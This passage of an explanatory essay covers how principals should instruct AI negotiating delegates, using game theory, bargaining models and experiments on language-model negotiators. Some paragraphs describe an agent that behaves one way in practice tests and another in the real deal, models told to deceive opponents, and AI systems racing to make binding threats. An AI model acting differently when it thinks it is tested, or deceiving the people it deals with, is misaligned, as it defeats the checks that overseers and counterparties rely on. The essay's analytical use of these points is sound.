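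Suppose the buyer and seller of the car each use a delegate that is either fair and proposes $18,500, or hard and holds out for a better price. If both delegates are hard, the talks fail half the time. The table gives each side's average gain in dollars, with the seller's first.

| | Buyer's delegate is fair | Buyer's delegate is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's delegate is fair | 1,500 and 1,500 | 500 and 2,500 |
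| Seller's delegate is hard | 2,500 and 500 | 750 and 750 |

Being hard pays better whatever the other delegate does, so both are hard and each side averages 750 dollars, half of what each could have had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Tennenholtz (2004) found a solution in *Program Equilibrium*. In the car example, each principal submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, be fair. Otherwise, be hard." The programs compare their texts and find a match, so each side gains 1,500. If the buyer submits any other program, the seller's program bargains hard, and the buyer gets 750 at best. Neither side gains by switching, so the pair is stable. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

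Tennenholtz proved that the same method can support any result the players can reach by choosing independently, as long as each gets at least what it could guarantee itself even if the other tried to minimize its payoff. For the car, that minimum is 750 dollars. Two matching programs could have the seller's delegate play hard three times in four and the buyer's always play fair. The seller would then average 2,250 dollars and the buyer 750, and the buyer still couldn't gain by switching programs. Readable programs can prevent a standoff, but the principals still have to bargain over which program to use.

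*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) extended the idea to any device that can respond to the other side's device, including a human lawyer. In its divorce example, a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and fights everyone else. Each spouse does best by hiring a flexible lawyer, whatever the other spouse does.

Kalai and colleagues also added a joint lottery. Suppose two firms are deciding whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns 10, each earns 1 if both enter, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. If the firms choose independently, the best equal result is an average of about 2.8 each. In the lottery, each side submits a random number between 0 and 1, and the result is the part of their sum after the decimal point. Neither side can steer this result, so it can fairly decide which firm enters, and each then averages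 5. Their theorem covers every two-player game with a finite set of choices, and both players remain free not to commit.

Conditional instructions can also be circular. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that both advertise televisions at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. They solve this by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on its final action. Two AI negotiators each told to beat the other's offer would need a similar rule.

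Tennenholtz's program is also brittle, since an extra space in one copy would make both delegates bargain hard. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) built programs that look for a mathematical proof about how the other program will act. These can cooperate with programs whose text differs from their own, and they never cooperate with one that defects. Other programs simulate their opponent instead. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that these cannot reach all of Tennenholtz's outcomes unless both programs have access to the same random numbers.

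### Proving which instructions are in force

In Tennenholtz's model, both sides hand their programs to a computer that runs them, so neither can show one program and use another. An AI negotiator usually runs on a system that its own principal controls, and the other side sees only its messages. A seller who receives a copy of the buyer's prompt would still need to know that:

- the buyer's agent is using this exact text and has no other instructions
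- the model is the one the buyer named
- no person or program changes the agent's messages before they go out
- all of this will stay true until the deal closes

Showing the other side a copy of the instructions doesn't prove that the agent is running on them. A buyer can show the seller a prompt with a limit of 18,000 and run one with a limit of 20,000. People make false claims of this kind when nobody can check them. In the experiment in *Lying about Delegation* (2015), proposers in an ultimatum game could say that a third person had decided the split, and a significant share said so after deciding it themselves.

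Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) analyzed such swaps in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They proved that if each side can always substitute a program that looks the same to the other but acts differently, the stable outcomes are the same as if neither could read the other's program, at least when neither side chooses its program at random. In the car example, both delegates go back to being hard. Katz's result for contracts is similar. But cooperation doesn't require full transparency. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, the more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation was stable.

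The seller could also test the buyer's agent with practice demands. But as Duclaux and colleagues point out, a program can behave differently on any input the tests leave out. The agent might refuse 18,500 in every practice round and accept it when the real demand arrives. Tests prevent this only if the agent cannot tell a test from the real negotiation.

Running both agents on a neutral party's computer would be better evidence of their instructions, if both sides trust that party. An easier step is to publish a digital fingerprint of the prompt, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. It would show that the text hasn't changed since then, but not that the agent is using it. Some processors can sign a fingerprint of the software they have loaded, with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. If that fingerprint covers both the model and the prompt, the seller has good evidence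 of what is running on that machine. The buyer could still bypass the agent by phoning the seller and offering more.

The other side must also be able to work out what the instructions will lead to. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent when all the names in the code were meaningless. Strategies that made random choices were harder to predict. Current models would probably do better.

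Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs that could read each other's code, and let them revise the programs over ten rounds. Some copies were told to deceive their opponents when it helped, but they did not score much higher than those opponents.

These experiments used ordinary code, which is easier to predict than a language model with a prompt. A model can answer the same message differently each time, and a clever argument might lead it to exceed its limit. A buyer who wants the seller to believe in a limit of 18,000 would therefore do better to have a neutral party run a few lines of code that block any price above it than to show the seller a sternly worded prompt.

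## Should the delegate be told the true reservation value?

A buyer who keeps the instructions secret still has to decide what to write in them. The used-car buyer, who values the car at 20,000 dollars, could tell the delegate that figure, give a lower limit such as 18,000 dollars without revealing the true value, or set no limit and have the delegate bring back every serious offer for a decision.

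### The case for the true figure

A delegate can use the reservation value both as a limit and as a measure of how good each deal is. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI negotiators, uses it both ways in its prompt for a buyer. The agent's payoff is the reservation price minus the price it pays, or zero if the talks fail. The prompt also forbids the agent to accept a price above the reservation price or to reveal that figure in a message.

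A false reservation value distorts how the delegate judges offers, as well as the limit it will accept. Suppose a buyer values a car at $20,000 but tells the delegate it is worth $18,000. The delegate will treat a price of $17,900 as a gain of $100, when the buyer really gains $2,100. It may then lose the car by arguing over a $150 inspection fee.

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who hopes to pay 500 dollars but would go to 1,000 if necessary. The buyer's delegate needs the higher figure to judge when to accept, counter or walk away. A principal who writes down both a target and a limit has less reason to misstate either, and the delegate can then push for 500 without rejecting a deal at 900.

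On the other hand, a delegate can't reveal a number it doesn't have. AI negotiators also sometimes reveal or exceed the limits they are given, so a limit stricter than the true reservation value leaves some margin for error.

### When a tighter limit pays

The stronger argument for a tighter limit is that it can get a better price. Suppose the buyer knows only that the seller's reservation value is equally likely to be anywhere from 14,000 to 20,000 dollars. Suppose also that the delegate splits the difference between its stated limit and the seller's reservation value, and that there is no deal if the limit is lower. *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining* (2024) reports field evidence that real bargainers often do something similar, though they can only split the gap between offers, since neither knows the other's limit.

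With a limit of 20,000 there is always a deal. The seller's value averages 17,000, so the price averages 18,500 and the buyer gains 1,500.

With a limit of 18,000 dollars, a deal happens only if the seller's value is 18,000 or less, which is the case two times in three. In those cases the seller's value averages 16,000, the price averages 17,000 and the buyer gains an average of 3,000. Counting the times there is no deal, the buyer's average gain is 2,000, which is better by 500 dollars.

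For any limit L in this range, in thousands of dollars, the chance of a deal is (L − 14)/6 and the average price is (3L + 14)/4. The buyer's expected gain is therefore

(L − 14)/6 × (20 − (3L + 14)/4),

which is highest when L is 18.

| Stated limit | Chance of a deal | Average price | Gain per deal | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 100% | 18,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 19,000 | 83% | 17,750 | 2,250 | 1,875 |
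| 18,000 | 67% | 17,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 17,000 | 50% | 16,250 | 3,750 | 1,875 |
| 16,000 | 33% | 15,500 | 4,500 | 1,500 |

A buyer who sets the limit too low, at 16,000, does no better on average than one who tells the truth, and fails to get the car two times in three. Even the best limit for the buyer reduces the two sides' combined expected gain. The buyer gains an extra 500 dollars on average, but the seller's expected gain falls by 833, from 1,500 to 667.

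All of this assumes a delegate that splits the difference mechanically. A skilled delegate that knew the car was worth 20,000 could decide to bargain as if the limit were 18,000. Similarly, Dube found that in auctions a principal gains by misleading its delegate only when the delegate isn't already choosing well. A tighter limit therefore mostly helps when the delegate gives in too easily.

Some AI negotiators get smaller discounts when they are told they can spend more. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over cars, electronics and houses. They gave the buyers' agents one of five budgets, ranging from a fifth below the seller's wholesale cost to a fifth above the list price, and told them all to get the lowest price possible. The average discount shrank as the budget grew, and was nearly nine percentage points lower with the largest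 budget than with the smallest. Agents with generous budgets tended to accept the seller's price once it fell within the budget.

Part of that gap arises because an agent that keeps to a budget below the list price can only buy at a discount. The models may also have taken "budget" to mean the sum the buyer expected to spend, since people often use the word that way. The models are now old, and newer ones may bargain harder. A principal can easily check how the limit affects an agent's bargaining by running the same practice negotiation with limits of 20,000 and 18,000.

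### When both sides shade

Setting a limit tighter than one's true reservation value is called shading, and either the buyer or the seller can do it. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out what happens when both do. In their model, the buyer and the seller each submit a sealed figure. If the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, the sale goes through at a price midway between the two; otherwise there is no sale.

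Suppose each side's true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each knows only its own. One equilibrium has simple straight-line rules. A buyer with value v and a seller with value c submit

b = 2v/3 + 1/12 and s = 2c/3 + 1/4.

To see where the buyer's rule comes from, take the seller's rule as given. The seller's figures are then spread evenly from 1/4 upwards. If the buyer raises b slightly, a few more sales go through, each worth v − b. But the buyer also pays half of the increase in every sale that would have gone through anyway, which means those with a seller's figure between 1/4 and b. These effects balance when

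v − b = (b − 1/4)/2,

and solving for b gives the buyer's rule. The seller's rule follows in the same way.

A sale happens only if b is at least s, which means v − c ≥ 1/4. The buyer values the item more than the seller does half the time, but by at least 1/4 only 9 times in 32. The two sides still capture 27/32 of the possible gains, or 84 percent, because the sales they miss are the ones with the least to gain.

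In the car example, both values lie between 14,000 and 20,000 dollars, so a quarter of the range is 1,500 dollars. A buyer who values the car at 20,000 submits 18,500 and a seller who values it at 17,000 submits 17,500, so they trade at 18,000. A seller who values it at 19,000 submits about 18,830, which is more than the buyer's 18,500. They don't trade, although a sale would have given the two of them 1,000 dollars to share.

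The next table gives gains in dollars, averaged over all the values the two sides might have. In the middle row, the buyer shades optimally against an honest seller.

| Who shades | Chance of a sale | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 500 | 500 |
| Only the buyer | 33% | 667 | 222 |
| Both | 28% | 422 | 422 |

This is the same trap the aggressive managers faced, and different rules would not remove it. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved, also in 1983, that with values spread like this, no voluntary procedure can capture more than 27/32 of the gains unless an outsider adds money.

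People who are allowed to talk do better than that. In a sealed-offer game of this kind in *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining* (McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, 2003), subjects who could talk or write to each other beforehand captured 98 percent of the gains. The paper attributes this to negotiators disclosing information and the other side reciprocating. Theory gives little reason to expect this, because each side would gain by lying. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports persistent shading by other, warier subjects.

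AI negotiators may shade their offers, asking for more or bidding less than their true values, without being told to. Erdogan and colleagues ran sealed-bid markets with three buyers and three sellers, all copies of one model. When the agents knew their own values but only how everyone else's ranked, Claude Opus 5.5 captured 94.6 percent of the possible gains and Grok 4.7 captured 97.4 percent. When the agents also saw everyone's exact values, the sellers asked for more, the buyers offered less, and the shares fell to 64.1 and 62.1 percent. If a principal gives such a model a limit tighter than the true one, the offer is shaded twice, once by the principal and once by the model.

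### Misstating other preferences

A principal can also misstate how much it minds the risk of losing the deal. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied this for two people dividing a fixed amount by John Nash's bargaining rule, which picks the split that maximizes the product of their utilities. A person who dislikes risk gets less under this rule. Suppose 3,000 dollars are at stake, the seller's utility is proportional to the money he receives, and the risk-averse buyer's is proportional to the square root of hers. The rule gives the seller 2,000 dollars and the buyer 1,000. If the buyer claims to have the same attitude to risk as the seller, each gets 1,500.

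Each side does best to claim to fear risk as little as the rule allows, whatever the other claims, and the result is an equal split. Unlike misstating a reservation value, this lie wastes none of the gain from a deal, because both sides know the size of the gain and always agree. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) extends the analysis to several goods, where the lies can lead to the division that would arise if both people had equal budgets, told the truth and traded at market prices.

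A buyer who tells the delegate "I'd be heartbroken to lose this car" should expect it to pay more, even though no language model applies Nash's rule exactly.

The effect is harder to predict with software that learns from repeated play. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, by Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan, includes a game in which both users gain when they lie to their own software. One user has an option that is best whatever the other does, so software told the true payoffs always picks it, and that user earns 2. If the user exaggerates the payoff from the other option, the software starts to use that one, and the other side's software adapts. When both users misreport as well as they can, the first user earns close to 3, and the second is better off too.

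Kolumbus and Nisan also found that the textbook advice for people who bid in person is reversed when learning software bids for them. Users prefer to tell their software the truth when the winner pays their own bid, but gain by misreporting when the winner pays the second-highest bid. So a principal who shades or reports honestly in one procedure needs to check how the software behaves in another before doing the same there. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat the choice of model and prompt as a strategic game of its own and argue for a mediator at that stage.

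### Go-betweens who know a client's limit

Telling a delegate the true reservation value is safe only if the delegate works for the person who discloses it. *Optimal Agency Relationships in Search Markets* (Curran and Schrag, 2000) explains that estate agents traditionally all represented the seller, even the one helping a buyer search for a house, and had a duty to pass on whatever the buyer revealed. Buyers later began to hire agents who had to keep their information confidential.

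Curran and Schrag compared a system where agents tell the seller what they know about the buyer with one where they keep it confidential. In their model, sellers name a price and buyers take it or leave it. In their first example, the agent tells the seller whether the buyer is likely to value the house highly. Prices are then higher, sales happen sooner and buyers are worse off, though buyers and sellers together gain. They show that disclosure can also leave the two sides worse off in total, because a seller who knows that a buyer is keen may ask too much and lose the person who wanted the house most. Studies of the actual change between the systems found that sales went faster when agents kept buyers' secrets, which in their model implies that confidentiality was better overall. A buyer whose AI negotiator comes from the dealer or the marketplace should find out whom it works for before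 telling it the most they would pay.

Psychologists began studying go-betweens in the laboratory in the early 1990s. Valley, Blount and colleagues (1992), in *Agents as information brokers*, examined how disclosure by agents affects what the parties agree. An overlapping team, Bazerman, Neale and colleagues (1992), in *The Effects of Agents and Mediators on Negotiation Outcomes*, found that a property sold for more, but talks failed more often, when the parties used an agent than when they dealt directly. Using a mediator did not affect the price. A higher minimum price on the seller's side would have had both of the effects seen with agents, but the results do not show that the agents were using one.

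A neutral mediator can make good use of information that would do harm if an opponent had it. Erdogan and colleagues had an AI mediator look for the mutually acceptable exchange with the largest total gain. Given both sides' exact values, it came close to the best possible result. In the same markets, agents that negotiated directly did better when they knew only how the other side ranked the goods.

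### Referral in place of a number

Many principals don't know their own reservation value. A couple selling a house may not know the lowest price they would accept until they get a real offer with a moving date. If the delegate must bring every offer back to them, they can put off deciding, and the delegate has no secret figure to leak.

A delegate that doesn't know the reservation value can't accept offers itself, so the principal has to spend time reviewing them. The delegate also can't tell which offers are worth relaying or when to stop negotiating, so it needs at least a target. And a seller who learns that the delegate can't accept an offer may save the best one for someone who can.

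Principals can combine referral with a tighter limit. Suppose the car buyer lets the delegate settle alone at any price up to 18,000 dollars and refer higher offers back. One seller in three has a reservation value above 18,000, and these values average 19,000. If the buyer splits the difference between the seller's reservation value and the true limit of 20,000, the buyer gains an average of 500 dollars on these sales. The buyer's expected gain across all sellers rises from 2,000 to about 2,170.

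It rises only if the other sellers don't know about the arrangement. A seller at 16,000 would have got 17,000 from the delegate, but gets 18,000 by refusing and waiting for the buyer to step in. If every seller does this, the buyer is back to 1,500, the same as with a limit of 20,000. The delegate should therefore not reveal what it may refer to the buyer. Whether it may also lie about its limit is a legal and ethical question.

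### Stating trade-offs across several issues

A price limit is little help when the seller offers winter tyres and a quick handover for another 500 dollars. In *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982), Howard Raiffa recommended scoring every issue on a common scale, so that a delegate can compare any two packages by adding up points.

The buyer starts with the price. If the range from $20,000 down to $17,000 gets 60 points, each point is worth $50. The buyer then scores each other issue by the price difference that would exactly make up for it. If having the car this week instead of in a month is worth $1,000, it gets 20 points.

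| Issue | Best outcome | Middle outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 17,000: 60 points | 18,500: 30 points | 20,000: 0 points |
| Handover | This week: 20 points | In two weeks: 8 points | In a month: 0 points |
| Winter tyres | Included: 12 points | | Not included: 0 points |
| Warranty | Six months: 8 points | Three months: 5 points | None: 0 points |

The buyer's best alternative gets a score too. If the other car costs 20,000 and is available in two weeks without tyres or a warranty, it scores 8, and the delegate should refuse any package that scores lower.

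Suppose the seller offers the car for 18,500 in a month, with no extras, or for 19,000 this week with the tyres. The cheaper package scores 30 and the more expensive one scores 52. A delegate given only a price limit of 18,500 would take the worse deal.

With a scoring table, shading also does the least damage when it is applied only to the minimum score. A buyer who wants a tougher delegate can raise the minimum from 8 points to 25 and leave the rest of the table alone. The delegate then demands more but still seeks what the buyer values. If the buyer instead pretends that the tyres are worth only 100 dollars, the delegate will turn them down at 300, although the buyer would have paid 600 and the seller would have taken 200.

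"Price matters most" is a poor substitute for points because it doesn't specify how much of one issue to trade for another. Adding points assumes that the issues don't affect each other, which isn't always true. For example, winter tyres are worth less to a buyer who gets the car in a month, when the snow has nearly gone, so that buyer should score tyres and delivery date together.

Language models may not make good use of such a table. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that in talks over several issues, the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on the agents' priorities. Making the agents spell out what they wanted in return for each concession did not make the agreements more efficient. So a principal should write down the opening package as well as the points, and can use a few lines of code to add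 up the points.

Telling the delegate what the other side wants helps less than expected. In Cosentino and colleagues' experiments, agents that had this information understood it well but did not reliably get better deals. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that the side that did not know the other's reservation price did better, the opposite of what game theory predicts.

The delegate needs the exact points, but it may only have to tell the other side how the issues rank. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with agents that traded two kinds of goods. GPT-6 Sol agents captured 98 percent of the possible gains when they knew each other's ranking. They captured 91 percent when they knew the exact values, partly because they pressed harder for their own share. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did better with exact values, capturing 86 percent compared with 72 percent with rankings. With ten kinds of goods,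 good trades were harder to find, so exact values helped nine of the ten models. For a car negotiation with four issues, a ranking is probably enough.

### When the limit should move

A principal should recalculate its reservation value whenever its alternatives change. Harvard's Program on Negotiation advises listing all plausible alternatives and estimating the value of each.

If the price of the other car drops to 19,000 dollars, the buyer's reservation value does too. A shaded limit should fall by less. With the same spread of sellers, the best stated limit is 14,000 plus two thirds of the amount by which the buyer's value exceeds 14,000, so it falls from 18,000 to about 17,330. Buyers should weight uncertain alternatives by their probability. A buyer who can wait, and who has an even chance of finding an equal car at 18,000 and will otherwise pay 20,000, should walk away above 19,000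 unless the risk bothers them.

A human agent can be liable for failing to tell a client that a price is out of date. *Salesperson's duty to obtain highest price*, a note from the British Columbia Real Estate Association (BCREA), describes a Canadian case in which an agent had listed units for an owner, including two at $24,450 and $28,450. Prices then rose sharply, and in January 1981 the owner sold those two for about $50,000 each. The judge did not blame the agent for the original prices, but held that by 30 September the agent knew or should have known that the market was rising fast, and had a duty to tell the owner.

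An AI negotiator that sees only "limit: 20,000" cannot tell when the figure is out of date. The buyer should add the reason, for example that an equally good car is for sale at that price, and ask the delegate to check the advertisement before it accepts anything. The buyer can safely let the delegate lower its limit without asking when a cheaper car turns up. Raising the limit should need the buyer's approval, because a seller can easily claim falsely that the other car has gone.

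## When should the delegate be bound to a firm position?

A buyer who will raise the limit after a phone call has some protection against a bad deal, but the seller can ask for the call. To put pressure on the seller, the buyer needs a commitment that is hard or impossible to undo. Such a commitment can win a better price, but the buyer can also lose the car, because the seller may have made a commitment too.

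### What makes a position firm

The buyer in Schelling's house example could also commit himself by betting a third party 5,000 dollars that he won't pay more than 16,000. Buying at 17,000 would then cost him 22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. But the third party wins nothing if the house sells for 16,000, so the seller can threaten to sell at that price unless the third party cancels the bet for a small fee. The bet therefore works best when the third party is hard to reach or is known never to renegotiate.

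More often, people stake their reputation on a position. A company with a thousand suppliers can tell each one that conceding to it would mean conceding to all the others. Schelling points out that this works only if others can see the company's first position and the final terms. Otherwise, the company can give way without hurting its reputation. A company that wants its AI negotiator's prices to look firm should therefore avoid confidential discounts.

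Having a reason for the number also makes it easier to hold firm. A seller who insists on $19,437 will have trouble explaining why $19,400 won't do, whereas a policy of charging everyone the same price is easier to defend.

An AI delegate has no career or pride to stake on a firm position, so the commitment has to come from its principal's reputation or from the system around the model, such as a price check that a neutral party runs.

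### When both sides commit

Suppose the car's seller and buyer settle at 18,500 dollars if neither has committed, so each gains 1,500. Either principal can instead bind its delegate to a price that gives the principal 2,400 of the 3,000 dollars at stake. The seller would commit to 19,400 dollars and the buyer to 17,600. A flexible delegate gives in to a bound one because gaining 600 dollars is better than gaining nothing, but two bound delegates cannot agree. The table gives the gains in dollars, with the seller's first.

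| | Buyer's delegate is flexible | Buyer's delegate is bound |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's delegate is flexible | 1,500 and 1,500 | 600 and 2,400 |
| Seller's delegate is bound | 2,400 and 600 | 0 and 0 |

If the seller commits first and the buyer sees it, the seller gets 2,400. If they choose at the same time, each wants to do the opposite of what the other does, and nothing determines which one will yield. Game theorists call this Chicken, after the dare in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

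The game also has an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random. Let p be the probability that the buyer binds its delegate. The seller expects

2,400 × (1 − p)

from binding its own delegate and

600 × p + 1,500 × (1 − p)

from leaving it flexible. These are equal when p is 0.6. Each side then commits 60 percent of the time, the talks fail 36 percent of the time, and each side expects 960 dollars. Both would do better if neither could commit at all. For the seller, committing to 19,400 pays only if the buyer is less than 60 percent likely to have committed.

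Smaller demands do much less damage:

| Gain each side tries to lock in | Chance that each commits | Chance that talks fail | Each side's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 20% | 4% | 1,440 |
| 2,100 | 40% | 16% | 1,260 |
| 2,400 | 60% | 36% | 960 |
| 2,700 | 80% | 64% | 540 |

### Commitments that may give way

Few real commitments are certain to hold. Vincent Crawford published the first formal model of uncertain commitments in 1982, and Dutta (2011) describes and extends it in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*. Each side announces a demand and then privately learns the penalty it would face for backing down. If the demands clash, each side either sticks to its own or accepts the other's offer. Crawford found that when a high penalty is unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of deadlock, which is surprising because weak commitments sound less dangerous than strong ones.

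A simplified version of the car example shows why. Suppose an attempt to lock in 2,400 dollars holds 30 percent of the time and otherwise leaves the delegate flexible. If the buyer makes such an attempt, the seller expects 1,365 dollars by also trying and 1,230 by not trying. If the buyer doesn't, the seller expects 1,770 dollars by trying and 1,500 by not trying. Trying is better in both cases, so both sides try, and the talks fail the 9 percent of the time that both attempts hold. A seller facing a buyer who tries does better by not trying only if attempts hold more than 60 percent of the time.

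In Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen's 2008 model, each side chooses how much to demand, and Dutta reports that both demand everything. If the buyer's commitment holds, the seller gets nothing no matter what they demand, so they plan for the case where it fails, and demanding everything earns them the most in that case. If each commitment holds half the time, the car goes to the dealer in the quarter of cases where both hold, and each side gets 1,125 dollars on average. According to *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, this clash can be unavoidable if the sides can commit only before the talks start and can't be sure of succeeding.

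Ellingsen and Miettinen assume that a commitment is equally likely to hold however greedy the demand is. Dutta questions this because a buyer who would get almost nothing by giving in has little reason to give in, so a greedy demand makes the other side's commitment more likely to hold. In Dutta's version, the amount a side loses by backing down can take any value in a range, and both sides learn it almost exactly before they decide. If both would lose the same amount, deadlock never occurs. Dutta's example of these losses becoming known is a dispute in India between the government and the campaigner Anna Hazare over an anti-corruption bill. Nobody knew beforehand whom the public would support. Large rallies then meant Hazare would lose a lot by retreating, and the government backed down.

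If both sides know from the start how much each would lose by backing down, commitment mainly affects who gets more. Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, found that a side's share rises with the amount it would lose by backing down. Suppose the seller loses a dollar's worth of reputation for each dollar it backs down and the buyer loses nothing. In a simple version of the model, the seller then gets two thirds of the gains, or 2,000 of the 3,000 dollars.

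Demanding too much can still backfire. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models negotiations in which larger concessions cost more to make. Suppose two sides are dividing gains of $3,000, and each dollar conceded costs the side that concedes an extra dollar. The seller demands $2,400 and the buyer demands $1,500, so they are $900 apart. A buyer who gave in would get $600 but lose $900 for conceding, so the buyer holds firm. If this is the last chance to agree, the seller does better to concede, and ends up with $1,500 minus $900, or $600. A demand of $1,800 would at least have given the buyer a reason to concede.

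People commit more cautiously than most of these models predict. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had 288 people in Germany play the ultimatum game over 12 euros for 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. Refusal left the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with nothing. When only responders could commit to a minimum beforehand, theory predicted that they would insist on 10 euros, but most asked for about half. When both could commit, nearly everyone eventually chose 5 or 6 euros, and almost no talks failed. By the last round, pairs agreed over 20 percentage points more often with commitments than without. But 12 euros has an obvious equal split for both sides to settle on, while the car's buyer and seller have no such point because they don't know each other's reservation values.

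### The race to commit first

If the first side to commit wins, both sides will hurry to commit. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, where each offer binds its writer once signed. Both may sign before receiving the other's letter, and then neither can give way.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries that advanced AI systems could do this with far more at stake. He argues that agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences give in to credible threats when resisting would be worse, and make threats when they expect others to give in. Such an agent therefore gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to, which pushes it to decide early, when it knows little and has not thought for long. In his example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies heavily but use different formulas for what counts as a fair demand.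 When they meet, each treats the other as a bully, and they go to war.

One objection is that a clever system would see this coming and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the system is under pressure to commit before it has worked out which commitment is better. Another objection is that damaging fights over threats are fairly rare among people. He answers that an AI system could make a lasting commitment by changing its code, could prove that commitment more easily than a person could, and might have less reason to care about its reputation. He holds these views tentatively and does not claim that disaster is the likely outcome.

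*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent AI could escape the pressure to commit first by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. The author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw and made a narrower claim instead, that two sides can avoid disaster when their commitments overlap slightly.

For the car, a delegate could do this by refusing unfair demands some of the time. Suppose the buyer's delegate considers 18,500 dollars fair and the seller demands 19,400. The delegate accepts with a probability of 60 percent and otherwise walks away for good. The seller's expected gain from the demand is then 1,440 dollars, less than the 1,500 from a fair price. If the seller has a slightly different idea of fairness and wants a gain of 1,600 dollars, the delegate can accept 93 percent of the time without making the higher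 demand worthwhile. The rule deters the seller only if the seller knows about it in advance. If the seller has already committed to 19,400, the buyer has a 40 percent chance of losing a gain of 600 dollars.

### How to word a commitment

The seller can put a firm price of 19,400 dollars into the delegate's instructions in several ways.

| Instruction | Result with a flexible buyer | Result with a buyer committed to 17,600 |
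|---|---|---|
| Absolute: "Never sell below 19,400" | Seller gains 2,400 | No sale |
| Conditional: "Hold at 19,400 unless the buyer proves a commitment of their own" | Seller gains 2,400 | Seller gains 600 |
| Time-limited: "Hold at 19,400 until Friday" | 2,400 if the buyer can't wait, otherwise 1,500 | A delay, then 600 |
| With an escape clause: "Hold at 19,400 unless an independent inspection finds a fault" | 2,400 if the car is sound | No sale if the car is sound |

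The conditional instruction is never worse for the seller than staying flexible, provided the delegate can tell a real commitment from a bluff. If both sides use it and settle at 18,500, each gains 1,500. But a buyer facing a conditional seller can gain 2,400 by making an absolute commitment instead. The choice between conditional and absolute commitments therefore has the same payoffs and risk of a clash as the original choice between flexible and bound delegates. In a program equilibrium, readable instructions that tell a delegate never to yield to an absolute commitment can remove the temptation to make one, but following them can also lose a deal.

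A buyer who knows that the price will fall to 18,500 after Friday will wait unless waiting costs more than 900 dollars. A secret deadline is harder to exploit. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, modelled commitments that lapse at unpredictable times and found that bargaining becomes a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give way first. With a time limit, the parties can thus still reach some deals late that they would otherwise have lost, which suits a principal who can wait.

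Schelling also warns that an escape clause weakens a commitment if the other side can see it. "Unless circumstances change" is especially weak, because once the talks stall, both sides will want to agree that circumstances have changed. A clause that depends on an inspector's report is better, since neither side controls the report. A principal who can revise the mandate during the talks has an escape clause even if the instructions don't include one.

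A delegate can also help the other side make a concession without breaking a commitment. If the seller has publicly promised not to go below 19,400 for the car, the buyer's delegate can offer exactly that if the price includes winter tyres and a year's servicing.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Two principals who fear a clash could agree on 18,500 dollars before sending their delegates. But a seller who expects to gain 2,400 dollars by committing first has no reason to accept 1,500. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, note that each side may expect to win, or may claim to in order to get better terms. In a similar example from *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), whether two people should play Chicken or take five dollars each depends on how they would have played Chicken.

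Reducing the loss when both delegates are bound can also do harm. Suppose the principals arrange to get 300 dollars each in that case. Binding a delegate is now less risky, so in the equilibrium where each side randomizes, each does so 75 percent of the time instead of 60. Each side's expected gain falls from 960 dollars to 825.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way round both problems in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the game, or to both delegates' instructions, that leaves neither principal worse off however the delegates would have played. The formal definition starts with a game G, in which player i gets a payoff uᵢ(a) from each combination of actions a. First delete any action that always pays its player less than some other action, and repeat until none is left. Do the same for a new game G′, then match the remaining actions of the two games one to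 one, so that each combination a in G corresponds to a combination a′ in G′. G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if:

- for every player i and every a, uᵢ(a′) = mᵢ × uᵢ(a) + bᵢ, where mᵢ and bᵢ are fixed numbers for each player and mᵢ is positive
- uᵢ(a′) is never lower than uᵢ(a), and is higher for at least one player in at least one case

The first condition keeps the strategic problem the same, so we can plausibly assume that the players will play both games in the same way. The second condition ensures that switching games leaves no player worse off.

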